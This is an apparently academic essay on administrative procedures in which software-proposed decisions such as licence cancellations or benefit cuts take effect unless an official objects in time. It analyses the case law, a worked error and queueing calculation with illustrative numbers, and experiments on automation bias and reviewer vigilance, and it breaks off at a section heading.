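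Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter did not contain a decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that automation was changing how authorities make decisions and that the legal idea of a decision had to change too. In his view, an authority should not be able to disown a letter by saying later that the officer had been thinking something else.

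No official goes through a mental process when an objection window expires on an unread file. If a program had issued the café owner's licence in this way, the majority's reasoning might let the town say that nobody had granted it. If a program cancelled her licence, the same reasoning could help her argue that the cancellation was invalid, but it could also stop her from using an appeal that applies only to a "decision". Legislators can avoid both results by enacting that silence counts as approval or, as some Australian statutes do, that a computer's decision counts as an official's.

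European courts are more likely to look at the effect on the citizen. In *Case 1*, a comparative chapter in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and experts on nine other legal systems considered a hypothetical restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic payment. The platform blocks her application and shows a message that she is not eligible, without giving a reason. When she asks the office, an employee replies that the blocking amounts to a formal refusal. Zußner concludes that in Austria the blocking is a formal decision, which the owner can appeal.

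The German experts, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, have more doubt, because the message on the screen might inform her without settling her claim. They conclude that the message is a formal decision, because the office treats the matter as closed and its refusal to make a separate decision shows that the message was final. A court in Amsterdam ruled on a real example in 2022. A man had applied for pandemic support through an online form, which stopped him with a message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that his screenshot of the message was not a decision. The court disagreed, because the message gave a reason and was meant to have a legal consequence.

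On either approach the café owner could appeal against her cancellation without proving that any official had thought about it. Her right to appeal doesn't make an automatic decision lawful. In Germany, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and there is no room for discretion or judgement. The general rules on withdrawing and revoking permits usually leave the authority discretion. If an objection period in which no official reads the case does not count as human involvement, a German town that cancelled licences by default under those rules would be acting unlawfully. No German court appears to have ruled on this either.

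For EU institutions, Leonardo Parona reaches a similar result in Zußner and Wang's chapter. He considers the blocked application essentially a fully automated decision, and finds that the institutions could not make it without consent or a law authorising it. He also cites *La Quadrature du Net* (Case C-511/18), a case on automated analysis of communications data. The Court of Justice required an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before an authority took any measure against a person. If courts extended that requirement to licences or benefits, an objection window would satisfy it only where an official had re-examined the case before the deadline. But the ruling concerned surveillance, and courts might demand less for a café licence.

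American law gives more weight to the difference between refusing a benefit and taking one away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state stops their payments. A five-day period in which a caseworker may object would not be such a hearing, because the recipient takes no part in it. The chapter's American experts, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, are less sure about someone who never received the payment. They cite the case of a man who blamed a computer error for the loss of his pandemic stimulus payment. A federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether the tax authority had acted wrongly, because it found that he had not shown a sufficient injury.

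### Who must answer for the decision

Legislators can make someone responsible for a decision without requiring anyone to review it. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares several ways of doing this. Spanish law attributes an automated act to the public authority even if no civil servant was directly involved. Austria generally requires an authorised official to approve a written decision, but its federal tax law treats a decision as approved if the authority's own computer system generated it. Under Italy's Law 132/2025, the individual official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for any measure in which an authority has used AI.

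Ferrari Zumbini infers from the Italian law that officials must be able to examine each output before it becomes final, must be free to override it and must not accept it passively. An objection window gives officials the opportunity to examine and override outputs but does not make them use it. An official with four hundred files could be responsible for hundreds of outcomes in cases she never had time to read. Making her responsible gives citizens someone to blame without improving the outcomes.

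A duty to give reasons is more demanding. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) consider an authority that refuses a kiosk licence by citing only an AI program's negative opinion. According to Zußner, an Austrian authority cannot cure this refusal by supplying the missing reasons during the appeal. Wang says the same of China, and adds that an authority cannot provide human reasons afterwards for a decision in which no human took part. An official who let the café owner's deadline expire without opening her file would have this problem, since he had no reasons at the time. German authorities, by contrast, can still supply missing reasons during an appeal or in court, so a German official could read the file for the first time after the owner complained.

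The software could record its reasons, such as "no matching insurance policy found". This would help the owner, who could then point to the misspelling. But the record would explain only why the program proposed the cancellation, not why the official let it happen.

### Whether existing law is enough

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the safeguards of administrative law were inadequate for automated systems because they treat making a rule and applying it to a person as separate activities. Programmers do both at once when they translate a statute into code, often without public consultation or a hearing for the people affected. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. She did not think human review solved the problem, because automation bias can turn a program's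 suggestion into the final decision. Her proposed remedies included audit trails, training in automation bias, and requiring hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

Citron's criticism of hearing officers who trust the computer too much applies even more strongly when a decision takes effect unless an official objects in time. The hearing officer has at least met the person and heard her objections. An official who misses an alert has done neither, and can't explain why he relied on the computer's decision because he never considered it.

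Palmiotto objects to making protection depend on whether a decision was solely automated, because software often shapes a decision without making it. She cites a British tool that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, which determined how closely officers examined each application. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. Palmiotto proposes classifying systems by what they actually do and asking which rights each one affects. This would suit default-to-execute procedures, because a court could ask what the software did to the café owner without first settling whether an inactive official counted as involved. But it would give authorities less certainty than a rule that either applies or does not.

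Cary Coglianese takes the opposite view from Citron. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argued that American agencies could use machine learning responsibly within existing administrative law. In their view, the agency has not given its power away, because officials still choose the system's goals. They assessed fair procedure using the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. If well-tested software makes fewer mistakes than overworked officials, this test may favour the software. Coglianese has since continued to compare software with human decision-makers, who can be biased, inconsistent and hard to question about their reasons.

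This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a decision is fair only if a person made it, but it does less to justify the objection window. If the town's software is accurate enough to cancel licences alone, the town should test it and say so; otherwise, an official has to read the files. A court applying the *Mathews* test would want to know how often the software is wrong, and a low override rate cannot show that if officials never opened most of the files.

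## What the default does to errors: a worked calculation

The number of mistakes that take effect by default depends on how often the software is wrong and how much of its output officials have time to read. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### One office under two procedures

Suppose officials can review 100 cases a day (*c* = 100) and *a* cases arrive each day. Software proposes an action in every case, and 2% of its proposals are wrong. Officials stop 70% of the wrong proposals they review and none of the correct ones. They choose cases to review without knowing which proposals are more likely to be wrong.

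If no more than 100 cases arrive, the two procedures give the same result. Of 100 proposals, 2 are wrong. Officials stop 1.4 of these on average and the other 0.6 take effect, which makes three errors a week.

If more than 100 cases arrive in a day, officials cannot review them all. The unreviewed share is 1 − c/a, where c is the number of cases they can review in a day and a is the number that arrive. At 200 arrivals a day, it is 50%. On average, the 100 reviewed cases contain 2 wrong proposals, of which officials miss 0.6. The 100 unreviewed cases also contain 2. Under a default-to-execute procedure, the unreviewed cases take effect at the deadline, so there are 2.6 wrong actions a day. Under an approve-first procedure, only the 0.6 take effect, but the backlog grows by 100 cases a day.

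| Cases arriving per day | Unreviewed share (default-to-execute) | Wrong actions per day (default-to-execute) | Wrong actions per day (approve-first) | Daily growth of backlog (approve-first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 120 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 200 | 50% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 18.6 | 0.6 | 900 |

Overload therefore leaves actions unreviewed under the objection procedure and delays them under the approve-first procedure. After 60 working days at 200 arrivals a day, the approve-first office has 6,000 files waiting, and anyone who applies that day will wait 60 working days. The software's proposal was right in about 5,880 of those files.

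The unreviewed mistakes are harder to see than the delay. Officials in the default-to-execute office stop 1.4 wrong proposals a day whether 100 cases arrive or 1,000, so the override rate falls from 1.4% to 0.14% and a manager might think the software had improved. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded review, Naito (2026) argues more generally that undetected errors rise with volume while institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Volume can also rise suddenly. Naito notes that Japan's patent office received about 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in the month before, an increase that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. If the model office had been exactly at capacity, a jump of that size would leave 63% of its cases unreviewed.

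### Longer windows and faster reading

Queueing theory gives the same formula for the unreviewed share. Zhang (2009), in *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment*, studied customers who give up waiting, as callers to a busy call centre do. In an overloaded system, the proportion who leave unserved is (ρ − 1)/ρ, or 1 − c/a, where ρ is the arrival rate divided by capacity. This proportion does not depend on how patient the customers are. By the same reasoning, an office with lasting overload would not review a larger share of its files if it extended the objection window from 14 days to 28, because new files would keep arriving during the extra two weeks.

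A longer window helps when cases arrive unevenly. Suppose the software proposes 2,000 actions at once every 20 working days, an average of 100 a day, which is as many as officials can review. If the window is five working days, they can review 500 before the deadline, and the other 1,500 take effect unread. A window of 20 working days would let them review all 2,000.

Ordinary random variation matters much less. Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues derived a formula for the work that a single server loses when jobs expire at their deadlines (*Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging*, 2011). If we treat the officials as one fast server and assume that arrivals and review times vary as in the simplest queueing models, an office whose caseload exactly matches its capacity would lose about 0.1% of its review work with a ten-day window and 2% with a half-day window.

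Kruk and colleagues also found an advantage in letting jobs expire. In their model, a server at or above capacity that finishes every job eventually finishes them all late, whereas one that drops expired jobs can still do most of the others on time. However, an expired case in the office takes effect instead of disappearing, as an expired job does in their model. They proved that working on the job with the earliest deadline minimises the work lost, but this may not minimise harm, because officials who followed that rule would read a café licence due today before a benefit cut due tomorrow.

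Officials could also try to read all 200 files by spending half as long on each. If that halved the share of mistakes they caught, from 70% to 35%, they would miss 65% of the 4 wrong proposals, or 2.6 a day. This is the same number as if they had read half the files properly and let the rest take effect. Evidence from patent offices suggests that some loss of quality is likely. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed American examiners through promotions that gave them less time per application. The examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. An approve-first office keeps its errors at 0.6 a day only if its managers tolerate the backlog. If they press officials to clear it by approving faster, the office could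 end up with as many mistakes as under the default.

### When an unread case should take effect

An office that cannot review a case in time can let it take effect or hold it back. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm done by a wrong action, and D the cost of withholding a right one. Letting the case take effect costs p × H on average, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × D. It is better to let the case take effect if

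p × H < (1 − p) × D.

This is the same as H/D < (1 − p)/p. At p = 2% the right-hand side is 0.98/0.02 = 49, so the inequality holds as long as a wrong action does less than 49 times as much harm as withholding a right one. The limit falls to 9 if p is 10%, and to 1 if p is 50%.

Suppose a café owner loses €3,000 of summer trade (D) if the town withholds a licence she should have, and a wrongly issued licence does €5,000 of harm (H) to people who have to squeeze past her tables. The town should let a licence that no official has read take effect unless the probability that it is wrong (p) is above D / (D + H), which is 3,000 / 8,000, or 37.5%.

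For a benefit cut, D is usually small, because the office can make the same cut a few weeks later. Suppose the delay costs €100 once the office has recovered most of the overpayment, while a wrong cut does €8,000 of harm on average because some recipients cannot pay their rent and lose their homes. H is then 80 times D, so the office should keep paying until an official has read the file. But if the average harm were only €1,000, the rule would favour the cut as long as p was below about 9%. Opponents of default cuts therefore need evidence of severe harm or frequent errors to win the argument on costs alone. They can also object that the rule treats a euro lost by a poor household the same as a euro lost by the treasury, and ignores a recipient's right to a hearing before her payments stop.

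The rule assumes that a wrong action never takes effect if the office holds it back. If officials later review the held actions and miss 30% of the mistakes, holding an action back prevents only 70% of the expected harm, and the limit at p = 2% rises from 49 to 70. The benefit cut, with €8,000 of harm, still exceeds that limit.

Reviewing a case may be better than applying either default. Each review has a 1.4% chance of stopping a wrong action (2% × 70%), which is worth €70 for the café licence and €112 for the benefit cut. If a review costs €40 of an official's time, an office that lets unread cases take effect should hire more reviewers.

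De Chiara and Manna (2022), in *Corruption, regulation, and investment incentives*, compare two similar rules for new products whose harm is uncertain. Under "lenient authorization" a product is allowed unless an official finds conclusive evidence that it harms society. Under "strict authorization" it is allowed only if there is conclusive evidence that it benefits society. They conclude that the strict rule is better when the potential harm outweighs the lost opportunity. Corruption strengthens the case for the strict rule, because under the lenient one a firm can pay an official to hide bad evidence. In a default-to-execute procedure, a corrupt official would only need to leave the file unopened. But De Chiara and Manna also find that the lenient rule is always better if the government can set a tax based on the evidence the official collects. An unread file provides no such evidence, so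 this exception does little to defend a default that takes effect when nobody has read the file.

Some authorities already exclude cases where H is likely to be high. *Tacit consent explained*, a web page from Knowsley Council in north-west England, rules out deemed approval where an application could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. Such a list is a reasonable way to apply the rule without estimating H for every case, but it does not address p, which can change after the rule comes into force.

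Applicants can raise p by exploiting the default. An applicant who should be refused has a 30% chance of getting a permit if officials read every file, 65% if 200 applications arrive a day and 93% if 1,000 do. Suppose 100 more people a day notice this and apply, and half of their applications should fail. Arrivals rise from 200 to 300 a day and wrong proposals from 4 to 54, so p rises to 18%. About 41 wrong permits take effect each day instead of 2.6, and the break-even limit falls from 49 to about 4.6. The extra applications also add to the overload that attracted them. *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2007) models a similar problem, in which congestion makes patent examination worse and firms may respond with opportunistic applications. Their response depends partly on the application fee, so a town might discourage weak applications by charging more, though this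 would also discourage some café owners with good ones.

### Which mistakes people notice

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a computer should refuse access to a file unless a rule expressly permits it. This principle seems at first to oppose every procedure that takes effect by default. Saltzer and Schroeder based it on which mistakes people notice. A system that requires permission tends to fail by refusing someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. If a system instead allows access unless it finds a reason to refuse, its mistakes tend to let in people who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed.

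The argument applies well to permits, since someone who wrongly receives one has no reason to complain. Errors in p are therefore harder to discover for permits that take effect by default, and an office might keep using 2% long after the true figure has risen.

Applying the principle of "no access without permission" mechanically to benefits, however, would give the wrong result. It could mean no payment unless an official confirms that the recipient is entitled to it, which would make a cut the default. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* explains that the principle assumes refusal leaves everyone safe. That was reasonable when the purpose of a computer system was to use information, but software now also controls physical things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an internet attack prevented heating controllers from connecting to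 their server, and they restarted repeatedly until the heating failed. Refusing a person manual control then would have made matters worse.

An office should therefore ask which outcome leaves people safe if nobody looks at the case. For a benefit cut, that usually means continuing to pay, and for a new factory it usually means withholding the permit. But withholding a permit for an urgent repair to a dangerous roof may be riskier than granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles work best as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs a good reason but is not necessarily wrong.

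### Mistakes that pass through several stages

When one automatic action triggers another, officials may have several chances to stop a mistake. Suppose a wrongly cancelled café licence leads to a fine, then to a debt, then to a deduction from the owner's bank account. Officials review half the cases at each of these four stages and stop 70% of the wrong ones they see. They therefore stop 35% of the wrong cases that reach each stage, and the other 65% go through.

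If the four checks are independent, a wrong case passes all of them with probability 0.65^4, or about 18%. If they all fail together, the probability remains 65%. This could happen if officials at every stage rely on the same insurance register with the same misspelled name. Real procedures probably lie between these extremes. Under an approve-first procedure, an official must review the case at every stage. If the checks are independent, a wrong case passes all four with probability 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If they fail together, the probability is 30%, compared with 18% for four independent opportunities to object. Four approvals that depend on one faulty record can therefore be less protective than four independent opportunities to object, even when officials don't always review the case before the deadline.

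Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "separation of privilege" is to prefer a mechanism with two keys, held by separate people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident or deception can defeat it. Under that principle, the official who reviews the fine should check the café's insurance with the insurer rather than with the register that caused the cancellation.

Extra stages also need extra staff. If the same officials can do 100 reviews a day and 200 cases each pass through four stages, they can review roughly one case in eight at each stage. A wrong case then passes all four stages about 69% of the time, even if the checks are independent. This is slightly worse than a single stage where they review half the cases.

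Some mistakes can still be found after the last stage. The default-to-execute office with 200 arrivals lets through 2.6 wrong actions a day, or 52 in a month of 20 working days. If a random monthly check has a 10% chance of finding each remaining mistake, a mistake lasts ten months on average and the number remaining levels off at about 520. Without checks, there are 624 mistakes after one year and 3,120 after five. If each mistake adds €50 a month in fines, it costs about €500 on average before a monthly check finds it, but without checks the fines keep growing.

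Officials notice 70% of the mistakes they see, so for the monthly check to find 10% of mistakes, they must reread one in seven of all the actions still in force. After a year, that is nearly 7,000 files a month, but these officials can review only 2,000. An overloaded office would therefore have to hire auditors or rely on complaints from the people affected.

Even a well-staffed random check may be unable to detect some mistakes, such as when the file looks complete but the error is in an outside database. Suppose a fifth of all mistakes are undetectable. After five years, about 624 of these would still be in force, along with about 415 others, so the undetectable mistakes would make up 60% of the total.

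### Three changes to the procedure

A town could cap the number of cases that enter the objection window each day and make the others wait. When arrivals steadily exceed what officials can review, a cap only lets the office trade wrong actions for delay. At 200 arrivals a day, a cap of 120 reduces wrong actions from 2.6 a day to 1.0 but adds 80 cases a day to a backlog. A cap of 100 has the same effect as an approve-first procedure, because officials can then review every case they admit.

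A cap is more useful against a sudden fault. Suppose a bad update makes the software propose 5,000 wrong benefit cuts overnight, with a one-day objection window. Officials review 100 and stop 70, and the other 4,930 take effect. With a cap of 120, they would still stop 70, but only 50 would take effect. Since officials normally stop one or two cuts a day, stopping 70 would also give them good reason to switch the software off before the next batch.

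Naito favours a cap because hiring may not keep up with demand. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. He proposes measuring the work in each submission by features that a computer can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application, so that nobody has to read the submission to decide how much of the cap it uses. In a simulation, such a cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but he assumed the ranges of the inputs rather than measuring them.

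The second change is to switch to approve-first when officials fall behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Suppose 200 cases arrive each day for 20 working days, followed by a quieter period with 80 a day. The switch keeps 2,000 cases from taking effect unread. These contain 40 mistakes, of which officials later catch 28, but the office needs 100 working days to clear the backlog. The delay is worthwhile for benefit cuts, since recipients continue to be paid in the meantime, but not for summer café licences. Poland similarly suspends silent approval for small tax debts, but the trigger is a disaster or epidemic rather than workload.

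*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models write and test, suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the median review time, and monitoring the length of the queue. If a competent reviewer has too little time, the paper recommends letting the machine act within preset limits instead of queuing the action for human review. This at least avoids crediting officials with reviews they could not have done, but it suits an action with a low H, such as a minor permit, much better than a benefit cut.

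The third change is a reversal period, in which the office can undo an action after it has taken effect. Suppose 80% of recipients whose benefits the office wrongly cuts get them back quickly and suffer only €500 of harm, while the rest still suffer €8,000. The average harm falls to €2,000, or 20 times D, and under the break-even rule the default is now the better choice. If only 10% get their benefits back quickly, the average is €7,250 and the office should still keep paying. The result depends on how many recipients can understand the letter, reach the office and get an answer before the rent is due.

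A reversal period would do less for wrongly issued permits. If neighbours notice and report 10% of them, 2.3 of the 2.6 wrong permits a day remain in force. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a similar idea called "compromise recording", which means keeping a reliable record of break-ins to a computer system instead of preventing every one. They say that computer systems rarely use it because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the break-in. A town that relies on reversal should therefore have officials check a random sample of issued permits instead of waiting for complaints.

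### How the assumptions affect the result

The model assumes that officials choose files at random, which makes the default look worse than it need be. Suppose that software can flag a tenth of the cases, and that these contain half the mistakes. At 200 arrivals a day, officials could read all 20 flagged cases and 80 of the others, and wrong actions would fall from 2.6 a day to about 2.0 without any more staff. At 1,000 arrivals, officials would have time only for the flagged cases, and wrong actions would fall from 18.6 to 13. This supports the defenders' view that officials should concentrate on exceptions, but only if the software can identify its own likely mistakes.

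The 70% catch rate is also an assumption, which experiments on human reviewers can test. The calculation further assumes that officials never stop a correct action. If they wrongly stopped 5% of the correct proposals they reviewed, they would block 4.9 correct actions a day to stop 1.4 wrong ones. Even if their time were free, review would then be worthwhile only if H were more than 3.5 times D. It would still be well worth doing for the benefit cut, but for the café licence, where H is less than twice D, it would do more harm than good.

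## Experiments on people who must object in time

The officials in the worked calculation stopped 70% of the wrong proposals they reviewed. Experiments can test whether people stop that many, and whether they stop fewer when a proposal takes effect without their approval. Many of these experiments come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and their participants were pilots and drone operators, not officials. Researchers in that field call an approve-first procedure "management by consent" and a default-to-execute procedure "management by exception".

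### Consent and exception in simulated flight

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and the researchers did not tell them which. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both management by exception and manual control.

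This result favours approve-first procedures, but twelve people are too few to settle the matter. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment included something very like an objection window. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of computer support. At the three lower levels, the computer displayed the schedule in different ways, and the operator armed and fired the weapons. At the highest level, the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action before the computer armed and fired the weapons itself.

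During the half-hour sessions, superiors sometimes cancelled a target by sending a chat message. An operator who overlooked the message might destroy a target no longer on the list. At the highest level this could happen without any action on his part, while at the lower levels he would have to fire the weapon himself.

Operators destroyed eight wrong targets. Those with a veto destroyed more than those at the two middle levels, and Cummings and Mitchell infer that the veto operators had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. The evidence for this is weak because the differences between the levels were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group, one careless operator could have changed the result. Operators at the lowest level, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these mistakes than those at the middle levels,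 which complacency about automatic firing cannot explain.

The effect of workload was clearer. Each operator completed one session with seven unexpected events and another with thirteen. The operators destroyed one wrong target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The difference was statistically significant, although the busier sessions also offered slightly more opportunities for this mistake.

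Some overloaded operators ignored one or more drones, while others tried to supervise all four and missed most of their deadlines. Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, and another who tried to control all four and missed six. An official with too many files might also do better reading some properly than skimming them all, although under a default-to-execute procedure the decisions in the other files would take effect unread.

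At the third level, the computer was meant to help operators by highlighting busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. In the busier sessions, operators with this help performed worst of all, partly because they spent so much effort asking for deadlines to be moved. A dashboard that warns an official about next week's backlog could similarly distract her from the cases due today.

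Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for actions such as firing a weapon, where a mistake would be very serious, but may suit reconnaissance. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests more on the severity of a mistake than on their data on automation bias.

People can also miss mistakes when their consent is required. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automated systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the machine proposed, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not intervene.

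The pilots were particularly bad at noticing when the automated systems had misapplied an instruction, especially when the systems did more than the pilots expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the systems and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the systems would do next. An official could make the same kind of mistake by approving the cancellation of a café licence without realising that the program would also issue a fine. To avoid this, the approval screen would have to show everything the program would do if she approved.

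Olson and Sarter's study shows that trained professionals who have to approve an action can still approve the wrong one, so the approve-first office in the calculation might miss more than the assumed 30% of mistakes. They did not test management by exception, so their study cannot show which arrangement catches more mistakes.

### The pull of a default

Research on consumers and citizens gives stronger evidence that defaults affect what people choose. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. By the usual conversion, if half of people chose an option when they had to opt in, about 77% would end up with it when they had to opt out. The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant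 effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose the option.

Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An official may well treat the software's proposal as a recommendation, particularly if her managers bought the software because it was supposed to be accurate. But a proposal to stop someone's benefit would change the status quo, so it might influence her less than a proposal to renew a licence.

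Participants in these studies mostly made choices for themselves, such as whether to join a pension scheme. Many had no strong preference, and accepting the default was often sensible. An official, by contrast, is supposed to apply a rule to someone else's case, and her decision can be right or wrong. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect fewer objections when silence counts as approval, but it cannot show how many of the missing objections would have been justified.

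In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) asked 53 people to use a prototype that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them. Its three versions recognised medicines in the same way but differed in how they recorded entries. The first required the user to confirm each entry before the system recorded it. The second recorded entries automatically and offered an undo button. The third recorded them automatically and offered no routine way to undo them.

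Participants found the fully automatic version less disruptive but rated it lower for trust, transparency, autonomy, dignity and satisfaction. They preferred a system that saved them effort and still let them correct it. This gives some support to a reversal period. But You and Zhou measured people's opinions of the system and did not test whether they caught its mistakes. People may feel safer with an undo button that they would rarely use. The participants were also thinking about their own medicine, whereas an official who leaves a benefit cut in place loses no money.

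### Rare mistakes and quiet screens

An official who reviews proposals from good software will see few mistakes. Experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, suggest that this rarity makes the mistakes harder to catch. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, observers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

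A file stays on an official's desk until she has finished with it, so she does not need to concentrate as continuously as Mackworth's observers did. The rarity of mistakes is probably a greater problem for her. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

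The 30% happens to match the share of wrong proposals that officials miss in the worked calculation, where 2% of proposals are wrong. The match means little, because checking a benefit claim differs from spotting a hammer in a picture. The experiment is more useful as a warning that officials may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves. Better software would still be worth having, because officials would miss fewer mistakes in total. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 reviewed files, they would miss 16 mistakes when 10% of proposals were wrong and 3 when 1% were.

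*Rare Targets Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that many of these misses came from answering too quickly. Participants who could correct their last answer often caught their own mistakes. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves. For an approve-first office, the debate suggests that a short delay between clicking "approve" and the action taking effect could prevent some careless errors, but it would not help with files that nobody has opened.

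Software can also make people less observant when it gives no warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. The gauges showed everything the students needed to know, but some students also had an automated monitor that usually warned them of events and occasionally failed to. These students noticed 59% of the events that the monitor missed, while students without a monitor noticed 97% of the same events.

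This matters for default-to-execute procedures in which the software flags doubtful cases. If the software flags a tenth of the files, an official may reasonably read those first, but she may also start to assume that the others contain no mistakes. If she does, the objection window protects people only against mistakes in the flagged files.

Automation helps with routine work. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of research on aircraft cockpits, cites Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload, but also reduced their manual skills and their awareness of what was going on. Automation could therefore help an office process ordinary cases better while making it less able to deal with unusual ones.

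Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites research in which people working in groups made twice as many vigilance errors as people working alone. The review compares this to social loafing, in which people put in less effort because they expect others in the group to do the work. An alert sent to a shared mailbox creates the same risk, since each official who receives it can assume that a colleague will deal with it. The AI Act's two-person rule for remote identification is better designed, because each person must verify the match separately.

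### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias in a public-sector setting. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. If people trusted machines too readily, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

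Neither the first experiment, with 605 participants, nor the second, with 904, found evidence of automation bias. In the second, people were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again there was no automation bias, and this time the teacher's ethnic background made no difference either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

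These large experiments count against the idea that officials automatically defer to computers. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's, and an official could treat both alike and still check neither enough. The participants also had to read a short case and make an active choice, so the experiments could not detect the error of failing to open a file.

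The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

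About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers explained the difference and warned the last group that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but did not reduce bias by nationality, because people could override it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

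Participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone choosing at random between the two applicants would have agreed with the AI half the time. The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but this did not remove the discrimination.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concludes from the study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The data support this for hiring and lending choices like those in the experiment. An objection window might produce different results, because officials would probably depart from the AI's choice less often if they had to act to do so. That could reduce discrimination when the AI is fair and people are biased, and increase it when the AI discriminates.

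### Green's case against relying on oversight

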